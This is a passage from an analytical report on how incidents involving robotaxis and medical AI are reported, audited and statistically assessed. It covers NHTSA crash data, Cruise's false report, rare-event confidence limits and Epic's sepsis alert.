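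Ford did not learn of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, until weeks after they happened. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that these programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash such as airbag deployment.

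Consumer Reports wants manufacturers that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to have a duty to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition, pointing out that notice can come from any source. That covers a company that ignores a news report, but not a case like Ford's, in which the company had no notice of any kind for weeks. However, a manufacturer could avoid a duty based on technical ability by building cars that send back less data. The NTSB recommends requiring crash recording and automatic crash notification, which would make this harder.

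### The IIHS letter and NHTSA's answer

On 28 April 2026, IIHS (2026) wrote to NHTSA with a list of changes that would make the reports usable for research. It proposed judging their quality by whether a researcher can download the latest data, run a program and get usable results. IIHS said this was impossible, partly because many records are duplicates that contain different information.

NHTSA's reply to this and other comments, due for publication on 26 May, kept the order as it was.

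| What IIHS asked for | NHTSA's position |
|---|---|
| Monthly mileage by location for every fleet | Declined, because it would change the order's focus and add to the burden; the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates |
| The exact level of automation in use just before impact | Declined as a routine field; also available through an investigation |
| No redaction of entire narratives | The law protects confidential business information, but the agency will keep reviewing what it can release |
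| One up-to-date record per crash | No commitment, though it will consider how it publishes and presents the data |

The data do not reliably show whether the automation was on at impact or the driver had already switched it off, so an analyst cannot test a cut-off shorter than 30 seconds. The form also groups Levels 3 to 5, although a Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over and a Level 4 system does not.

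Redaction mostly affects outsiders, because NHTSA receives the full report. Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the narrative. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Lambert therefore matches Tesla's reports to news stories about fatal crashes, using the city, vehicle and time that remain visible. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November that an investigation had identified three more such crashes. Matching can show that a system was on shortly before a death, but not whether it contributed.

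NHTSA defends the order as an early-warning system that was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It estimates that companies already spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, or about two hours per crash. Burden is a weaker objection to requesting mileage than to most other requests. If all 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report automated-driving crashes spent two hours a month reporting their mileage, the total would rise by about 1,600 hours a year, or 8%. Splitting the mileage by location might take longer, but robotaxi companies probably already have records of where their cars drive.

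As NHTSA says, it can demand mileage during an investigation, but the public cannot. The order is the only national source of crash reports for these vehicles. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in July that the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". A planned regulation that would make the order permanent may be the next opportunity to change the system. Mondaq reported that NHTSA would propose the regulation in November 2025, but in May 2026 the agency still described it as planned.

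### Cruise's report on the October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what Cruise then told NHTSA. On a video call the next morning, employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the form required an account of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the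 same day, but did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash.

Cruise admitted providing a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors deferred the charge for three years. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) says NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports. The suspension of its operating permit, which Teslarati also mentions, probably cost the company much more than the two fines.

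The federal data always included the crash, so an analyst counting crashes would have counted it correctly. Only someone interested in what the car did after the first impact would have been misled. Jang found less serious omissions in other companies' narratives. A regulator therefore needs the recording as well as the company's account, and someone has to compare the two. NHTSA had the video of this crash within a day.

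### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting on 19 August 2025, according to its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, although most of them were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Some came in a single batch and others one by one. According to NHTSA, Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

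In October the agency sent Tesla a list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which listed more than 100 suspect reports. The agency asked when Tesla had first received notice of each of those crashes. It also asked for a history of every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, and for confirmation that Tesla had finished searching its older data for missed crashes. Another question was why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver. Answers were due by 21 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome, so it remains unclear whether Tesla broke the rules, and there is no finding that it delayed reports deliberately.

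Late reports can distort a safety claim even when the delay is unintentional. If 30% of a fleet's crash reports take more than six months to arrive, a company that publishes its results for the latest six months as soon as that period ends will leave out at least 30% of the crashes. The latest period will therefore tend to look safer than the one before. The company can correct for this by comparing periods only on reports that arrived within the same time after each period ended, and by publishing the date on which the count closed.

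### Adverse events from medical AI

American medical device makers must report to the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors and patients report only if they choose to. Most reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Like the Standing General Order data, it has no measure of exposure.

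In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 266 events in the database that involved devices using machine learning. Harm occurred in 16% of them, and another 66% involved a hazard that could have caused harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% arose from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. That may be because use errors are more dangerous, or because people seldom report one unless a patient was harmed.

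The reports often contain too little information to identify the cause of an event. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 and found too little information to decide in another 148, so the share of events in which AI might have been involved could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports for about 950 devices and concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

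The most serious error diagnostic software can make is easy to miss because it may look like an ordinary result. If a program marks a scan as normal and the patient's cancer appears a year later, the doctor may assume the cancer grew after the scan. Nobody files a report unless someone goes back to the first scan. A device with no reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems, may be safe, little used, or wrong in ways nobody has noticed.

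### Protecting the people who report

American aviation has tried to remove the fear of punishment from incident reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme and soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no such power, has received the reports and removed the names.

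The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who filed them, except when a report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it may still record the violation but generally waives the penalty. To qualify for the waiver, the violation must have been inadvertent and not involved an accident, and the person must have reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. Operators have a separate duty to report accidents.

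Voluntary reporting by pilots produces warnings that a compulsory system would probably miss, but it cannot show how often problems occur. Because pilots choose whether to report, a rise in reports about one cockpit system may reflect a new fault, more flights or a recent article about the problem. Voluntary reports would likewise be useful for finding out how an AI fails, but not for checking whether it causes 40% less harm.

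Robotaxi companies and hospitals could also combine compulsory and confidential reporting. Reporting injuries would stay compulsory, with penalties for breaches, so Cruise's conduct would still have been an offence. Remote operators and nurses could report near misses in confidence to a body that does not license their employer. NHTSA has declined to make companies report near misses because of the burden, but a voluntary channel for staff would be much less burdensome.

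### Remedies and their limits

Automatic logging removes much of the choice about what to record. If a car notifies its manufacturer whenever an airbag deploys, the manufacturer can count deployments without relying on owners to report them. Automatic logging works less well when no sensor can detect the harm, as with a missed diagnosis. The developer may also control the software that determines what is logged, so an outside auditor should test it, for instance by staging events and checking that each one appears in the log.

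If companies had to report mileage or patient numbers, outsiders could calculate incident rates, but an auditor would need to check those figures too. The auditor could check mileage against odometer readings, charging records and fares. NHTSA has rejected a general requirement for outside verification of crash reports, arguing that it would delay them. That is a fair objection to checking each report before a company files it, but auditing a sample afterwards would not delay filing.

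Penalties deter a company from concealing incidents only if it expects to lose more from them than it gains by concealment. Under the order, NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, or about $10 million for one report that is a year late, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company that sees a one in ten chance of being caught would expect the maximum fine to cost it about $14 million on average. If concealing a fault protected $1 billion of business, the fine would not be enough to deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. Criminal liability for individuals or the loss of a permit can change that calculation.

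All of these measures work better when the regulator can detect missing incidents without the company's help. It can do this by matching the company's reports against records from police, insurers or hospitals. NHTSA says it already checks police reports, news stories and complaints for signs of unreported crashes. A more systematic comparison can also estimate how many crashes appear in none of the sources.

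### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. The same method, capture-recapture, works on two lists of incidents. Suppose an operator reports 80 crashes, an insurer has records of 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The operator therefore reported 40 of the insurer's 50, or 80%. If it also reported 80% of all the others, its 80 crashes are 80% of the total:

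Estimated total = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different crashes. The estimated total is 100, so about ten crashes are on neither list. The estimate of 100 could be off by about ten in either direction through chance alone.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a crash's chance of being on the other. Real records often violate this assumption because serious crashes are more likely than minor ones to appear on each list. In the example below, the lists are independent among serious crashes and among minor ones, but not when the two groups are combined.

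| | True number | Operator's list | Insurer's list | Both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Minor | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| All together | 120 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 100 |

An analyst who used only the bottom row would estimate 100 crashes when there had been 120. Estimating serious and minor crashes separately gives the right total, so the analyst should divide the records by any factor that affects how likely a crash is to appear on each list.

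This kind of calculation doesn't help when an operator reports only crashes that somebody else already knows about. If the operator reported exactly the insurer's 50 crashes, the calculation would give 50 × 50 ÷ 50 = 50, and the operator's record would look complete. The second list should therefore come from a source the operator cannot see or predict, such as hospital admissions.

Errors in matching usually push the estimate up. If an analyst failed to recognise five of the 40 shared crashes, the estimate would rise from 100 to 114. Redactions make such errors more likely. The public federal files give only the month of a crash and omit part of the vehicle's identification number, and IIHS complains that some road names are missing too. NHTSA has fuller records and could do the matching itself without publishing them.

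### When a useless product is worth testing

Incentives also affect which products developers submit for approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff, 2022) models this as an interaction between a regulator (the principal) and a developer (the agent). The regulator wants to approve only products that work, while the developer wants to profit and may know more about the product than the regulator.

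Regulators often ask for a result that a useless product would produce by chance no more than 5% of the time. If approval is worth a profit R, a trial costs C and the chance of false approval is α, the developer of a useless product can expect to gain

α × R − C

The trial is therefore worth running whenever α exceeds C ÷ R. For a $10 million trial with $1 billion at stake, that ratio is 1%.

| Chance of false approval | Expected gain from testing a useless product |
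|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million |
| 2% | $10 million |
| 1% | None |
| 0.5% | A loss of $5 million |

If the approval threshold gives useless products a 5% chance of passing, many developers may put them through trials. Suppose 1,000 useless products and 100 good ones go to trial, and the good ones have an 80% chance of passing. The regulator will approve about 50 useless products and 80 good ones, so nearly two-fifths of the approved products would not work, even though each trial met the 5% standard. With a threshold below 1%, a developer who knows that a product is useless and cares only about expected profit would not run the trial.

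To keep the same 80% chance of passing, a good product would need a trial about 60% larger at a 1% threshold than at a 5% threshold. If the cost rises in proportion, testing a useless product also becomes more expensive, and the break-even threshold is about 1.5%. The rule would also allow a looser threshold for a product with little profit at stake, however much harm it could do. The rule is best understood as a limit that discourages bad applications, and a regulator should add its own judgement about the harm from a mistake.

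Bates and colleagues show that the regulator can offer several levels of approval, with larger rewards for stronger evidence, as long as a useless product's average reward is no more than the cost of the trial. For example, it could grant full approval, worth $1 billion, for results that a useless product has a 0.5% chance of producing, and a limited licence, worth $200 million, for weaker results with a further 2.5% chance. Each is worth an average of $5 million to the developer of a useless product, so together they equal the $10 million cost of the trial.

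The break-even threshold is stricter when evidence is cheaper to produce. A company whose cars are already on the road might spend only $100,000 analysing its existing logs. With $1 billion at stake, the threshold falls to 0.01%. The company could also try many definitions of a crash on the same data and submit the most favourable result, unless the regulator made it register one analysis in advance.

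No significance threshold can make up for missing incidents. Suppose an AI is exactly as safe as people, but its operator leaves out a fifth of its crashes. Over a distance in which people would have 100 crashes, the record would show 80. A gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the false claim that the AI is safer than people would pass at a 5% threshold and fail at 1%. Over ten times the distance, the record would show 800 crashes against an expected 1,000. The chance of such a gap is less than one in a billion, so the claim would pass any threshold a regulator is likely to set. The regulator therefore needs to check that the count is complete before testing the claim.

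## How much evidence rare harms require

Even a complete count of harms may be too small to support a safety claim. Road deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive tens of millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system causes harm at a constant rate of λ per mile, and each harm is independent of the others. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of no harm in n miles is e^(−λn). The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians take as the upper limit the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

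e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, an analyst who sees no failures in n miles can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n per mile.

Tesla's overview reports 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision caused by the performance of Full Self-Driving. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 3.8 collisions per million miles. European owners driving by hand have roughly one collision per million miles, so the record is compatible with a rate nearly four times theirs. By the same rule, 24 million kilometres without a relevant incident is compatible with up to one incident per 8 million kilometres. That would be a useful limit for collisions, but if "relevant" meant fatal, the limit would be about 20 times the American death rate.

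The rule also helps with cities where Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The table shows Waymo's benchmark rates multiplied by its mileage to June 2026.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's | Highest rate ratio the record allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.84 |
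| Atlanta area | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.58 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is good evidence that the cars' serious crash rate is at least 70% below the human rate. In Atlanta, the cars' rate could be 58% above the human rate, and an average driver would have about a 15% chance of matching their record.

### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need

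2.996 ÷ (1.02 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 294 million miles

without a death. The target moves with the benchmark. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, which would require only 272 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover the full distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

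Waymo's fleet has since made the distance achievable. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, including about 51 million in the previous three months. At that pace, it would have passed 294 million in August. But the fleet drove most of those miles after the company opened its service to the public, so Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release still holds.

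Waymo's record now also includes deaths. DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*, a law firm's web page, lists a fatal crash involving a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then ran over the rider and drove off. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. There may have been others.

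Each death raises the distance required. The table uses the exact Poisson limit for each count.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 465 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 617 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 760 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.03 billion |

With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, Waymo's rate would be 0.74 per 100 million, but the true rate could be as high as 2.3. The national rate would produce about 2.8 deaths over that distance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatalities.

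Leaving out the Tempe crash because the Waymo appears to have done nothing wrong would be fair only if the human benchmark also left out crashes in which the driver was blameless. Even then, the national rate is an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads, and because it counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record counts cars involved in fatal crashes.

The size of the improvement affects the required distance even more than the benchmark does. The next table shows how far a fleet must drive to have at least an 80% chance of demonstrating that its death rate is below 1.02.

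| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed | Time at Waymo's pace in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 billion | 3 years |
| 50% | 1.9 billion | 9 years |
| 20% | 14 billion | 70 years |

RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 5 billion miles of driving, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). A fleet that drove exactly that far would have only about an even chance of showing the improvement. A system slightly safer than people could therefore save thousands of lives a year without anyone being able to prove it from deaths alone.

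### What a well-supported result looks like

Once harms have occurred, the analyst needs a range instead of a single upper limit. The exact 95% Poisson interval runs from the expected count at which a result as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, to the expected count at which a result as low would have a 2.5% chance. For the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, the interval is about 49 to 82. Dividing by 49.96 million miles gives

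0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles

Compared with the human rate of 4.06, the estimated reduction is 68%, with an interval of 60% to 76%. Even a 60% reduction would be a large improvement. But the interval accounts only for chance, and a different judgement about which crashes people would report could move the result further than that.

When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the number of crashes in the smaller group limits precision. Waymo's example has 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, over 71.1 million miles, while the human benchmark has more than 900,000 crashes and so adds almost no uncertainty. The interval around the estimated reduction in crashes hardly changes once the benchmark exceeds 100 million miles, and the reduction would still be statistically significant if the benchmark had only 10 million. Critics sometimes object that Waymo's mileage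 is tiny next to the trillions of miles Americans drive, but that difference has little effect on precision.

For large counts, the margin of error as a fraction of the estimate is roughly 1.96 ÷ √x, where x is the number of harms. Kalra and Paddock used this approximation to show that measuring a death rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate of the time. The approximation fails for small counts. For two deaths, it gives an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, while the exact interval is 0.2 to 7.2. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises earlier studies, including RAND's, for using this kind of approximation, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the approximation.

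### Targets too strict to test

Some safety-critical systems have to meet much stricter standards than human drivers do. A common target in aviation is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. American driving causes about one death per 3.3 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 mph, so the aviation target is about 300 times as strict.

By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Ten thousand copies running continuously would need 34 years, and the engineers could not change the software during that time. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which predict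 future failures from past faults and repairs, do not remove the need for excessive testing.

Engineers might try to avoid the problem by running two separately written programs that check each other, but this depends on the programs failing independently, which Butler and Finelli identify as the key assumption. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But both may misread the same unusual situation. If even one in 100 of each program's failures were shared, the joint rate would be one in 10 million hours. Measuring how often they fail together would require about as much testing as showing directly that a system meets the target.

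Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work and notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by testing. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software.

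A simple calculation shows what testing can support. Suppose an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t ÷ (t + s)

Judged only on its operating record, a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of surviving a second year. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Confidence in higher reliability has to come partly from other evidence, such as how engineers designed the system and which faults they have ruled out.

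### Adding evidence from before the road test

Bayesian methods combine such prior evidence with the operating record, but expressing the prior belief in a convenient mathematical form can introduce unintended optimism. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) instead applies conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief that the evidence can justify, and the method calculates the least favourable result consistent with that belief.

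Suppose the aim is to show that the death rate is below p, here 1.09 per 100 million miles. From design analysis and simulation, the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than ε, a hundredth of p. The least favourable possibility is that the rest of the belief, 1 − θ, lies just above p, because a clean record is worst at telling such a rate from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the system meets the target are

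θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε) × n)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1.

| Confidence before driving | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

With strong prior evidence, 69 million miles can be enough, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With weak evidence, the conservative method requires more miles than theirs. In the 90% case, a single death would add at least 427 million miles, because a death is hard to reconcile with a system a hundred times safer than the target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares several methods on records that include deaths, including one with 43 deaths, and finds that every method requires prohibitively many miles.

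The weak point is the 90% starting figure. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in simulations of them. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are relevant prior evidence, but they cover only crashes that people have had, so they are little guide to deaths that a driverless car might cause in ways a person would not. Under the formula, an assessor who is already 95% confident would need no road evidence, so a regulator should examine the basis for the starting figure at least as closely as the miles driven.

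### When a frequent event can stand in for a rare one

Surrogate measures offer a faster answer. Hard braking is far more common than injury, so a fleet can measure it precisely within weeks. But the rate of injury depends on two things:

Injuries per mile = hard braking per mile × injuries per hard-braking event

If an AI brakes hard half as often as its comparator, and each hard-braking event is equally likely to injure someone, injuries from these events also halve. If it brakes hard half as often because it reacts too late, and each event is then twice as likely to injure someone, the number of injuries stays the same. The surrogate works only if the chance of injury per event is about the same for the AI and its comparator. It must also capture most of the ways the system can cause harm, and the logs must record it in the same way for both. Lin and colleagues describe the link between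 a measurable proxy and what it represents as an assumption that needs validation.

Frequent hard braking by human drivers can be a sign of tailgating or inattention, but software may brake hard for other reasons. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and in a few of those the Waymo may have braked for something that was not there. Counting hard braking would help find those cases, but it would have missed a crash near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. A Waymo had been stopped in a freeway lane for more than two minutes when an SUV pulled around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

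Medicine has a well-known example of a failed surrogate. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predicted sudden death. They suppressed the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, stopped early in 1989, patients who took the drugs died more often than those given a placebo.

Waymo's figures allow a limited test of less severe crashes as a surrogate for more severe ones.

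| Area | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 77% | 90% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 77% | 100% |
| All areas | 82% | 82% | 95% |

In each area, the reductions in injury and airbag crashes, which are more frequent, correctly predicted a large reduction in serious crashes and, if anything, understated it. This is encouraging for their use as surrogates, but the data come from one company, and the last column is based on about three Waymo crashes where 58 were expected.

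The prediction may not hold for deaths. Waymo's definition of a serious crash includes fatal ones, so the three it counted probably include the two fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. If the cars' death rate were 95% below the national rate, even one death over this distance would have been unlikely. Two deaths are too few to show that the cars reduce fatal crashes less than serious crashes overall, but they are a good reason not to assume that the 95% reduction applies to deaths.

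The evidence that hard braking predicts collisions in automated cars is weaker still. Tesla relied on this measure in Europe, where there were too few collisions to check whether it predicted them. The company could run that check in North America, where customers have driven nearly two billion miles with FSD. If hard braking is a good surrogate, there should be fewer collisions on the types of road and with the software versions for which FSD brakes hard less often than people do. Until someone shows this, less hard braking is better evidence of a smoother ride than of fewer injuries.

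### Looking at the results more than once

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false positive if the analyst runs it once. Companies update their figures repeatedly, and each update is another chance for a false positive. If an analyst looks at the accumulating data five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five looks at entirely new data, because each look reuses the earlier data. The chance of a false positive is about 25% with 20 looks and approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

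Waymo updates its comparison every few months. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that its results had "reached statistical significance in Atlanta", after 5.4 million miles. Testing repeatedly and announcing a city's result when it first reaches significance inflates false positives. That matters little here, because the reductions were 86% for injury crashes and 94% for airbag crashes. An average driver would have had about 36 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo had about five, a difference too large for any plausible number of repeated tests to explain. Waymo also says it publishes its benchmarks in advance and tests an outcome only when a calculation suggests there are enough data, which removes some of the freedom to choose. Repeated testing is a more serious problem for a company whose advantage is small or whose harms are few.

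If the company decides beforehand how many times it will look at the data, it can use a stricter significance threshold at each look. For five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

Other methods remain valid however often anyone looks, and one way to understand them is as a bet against the claim that the system is no safer than people. Let M be the number of deaths expected of human drivers over the miles so far, and x the number that have occurred. A bettor who starts with $1 and expects an 80% reduction would hold

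0.2^x × e^(0.8 × M)

The stake grows with every mile without a death and falls by four-fifths with each death. If the system is no safer than people, the bettor cannot expect to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A regulator can therefore check the stake every day and accept the safety claim once it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of accepting the claim if it is false.

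This freedom requires extra miles. With no deaths, the bet reaches $20 after 367 million miles at the national rate, compared with 294 million for a single test. With two deaths, it takes 762 million miles instead of 617 million. The extra miles are reasonable for a fleet whose results the public can see every quarter. Agreeing on such a rule would also stop a company from waiting for a good month before applying.

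### Adding up miles from different software versions

All these calculations assume a constant rate, but developers keep changing the software. Jang's study of robotaxi insurance pricing treats each release as a sudden change in risk. Waymo nevertheless combines miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic braking.

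A combined record measures the average rate of harm across versions, weighted by the miles each has driven. That average is a safe upper estimate for the current version only if the current version is no worse than the average. This is always true if updates never increase the rate. If an update does increase it, the miles driven by earlier versions can keep the average below the current version's rate.

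Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, installs new software and drives another 44 million without one. The combined total just meets the target of 294 million miles. On its own, the new version's record is consistent with a rate of up to 6.8 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly seven times the national rate. The earlier 250 million miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the update preserved the old version's safety.

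For common harms, a large fleet can test that assumption quickly. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a new version with the same rate would have about seven in 10 million miles. If the company raised an alarm at 12, it would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm if the rate hadn't changed, and roughly a 70% chance of noticing if it had doubled. Waymo's whole fleet drives 10 million miles in less than three weeks. Even a doubled rate would be well below the human benchmark of 3.77, so Waymo's claim about injury crashes could still hold after a fairly bad update. There is no similar margin for deaths, since a doubling in their rate could go unnoticed for years.

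Waymo's published totals also allow a rough check on recent versions. They imply about 26 injury crashes in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.71 for all earlier driving. Late reports or a change in where the cars drove could explain some of the difference, but the totals show no sign that injury crashes became more common.

Jang's model uses partial pooling, which gives each software version its own effect on the claim rate but lets older versions inform the estimate for a new one. The data contain little information about how much versions differ, so the estimate depends partly on the analyst's assumptions. When Jang used a common default, the predictions for hypothetical new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude. Jang therefore chose tighter assumptions, under which a version three times as dangerous as the average is unlikely before any data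 are considered. That may be reasonable for an insurer, which can raise its price later. A regulator deciding whether an update is safe should be more reluctant to assume this, because it is trying to detect bad updates.

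## Trials and outside validation of medical AI

A hospital can check a developer's figures in ways that a city with robotaxis cannot. It can run the software on its own patients and compare the output with what later happened to them. Testing software on patients who played no part in its development is called external validation, and it shows whether the software is accurate beyond the patients it was developed on. A hospital can also randomly choose which clinicians or patients get the software, which can show whether patients do better with it.

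### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

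In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published a test of a widely used sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations and that the tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. The tool raised alerts for 18% of all patients and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, whereas flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18%. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both missed by a clinician and identified by the alert.

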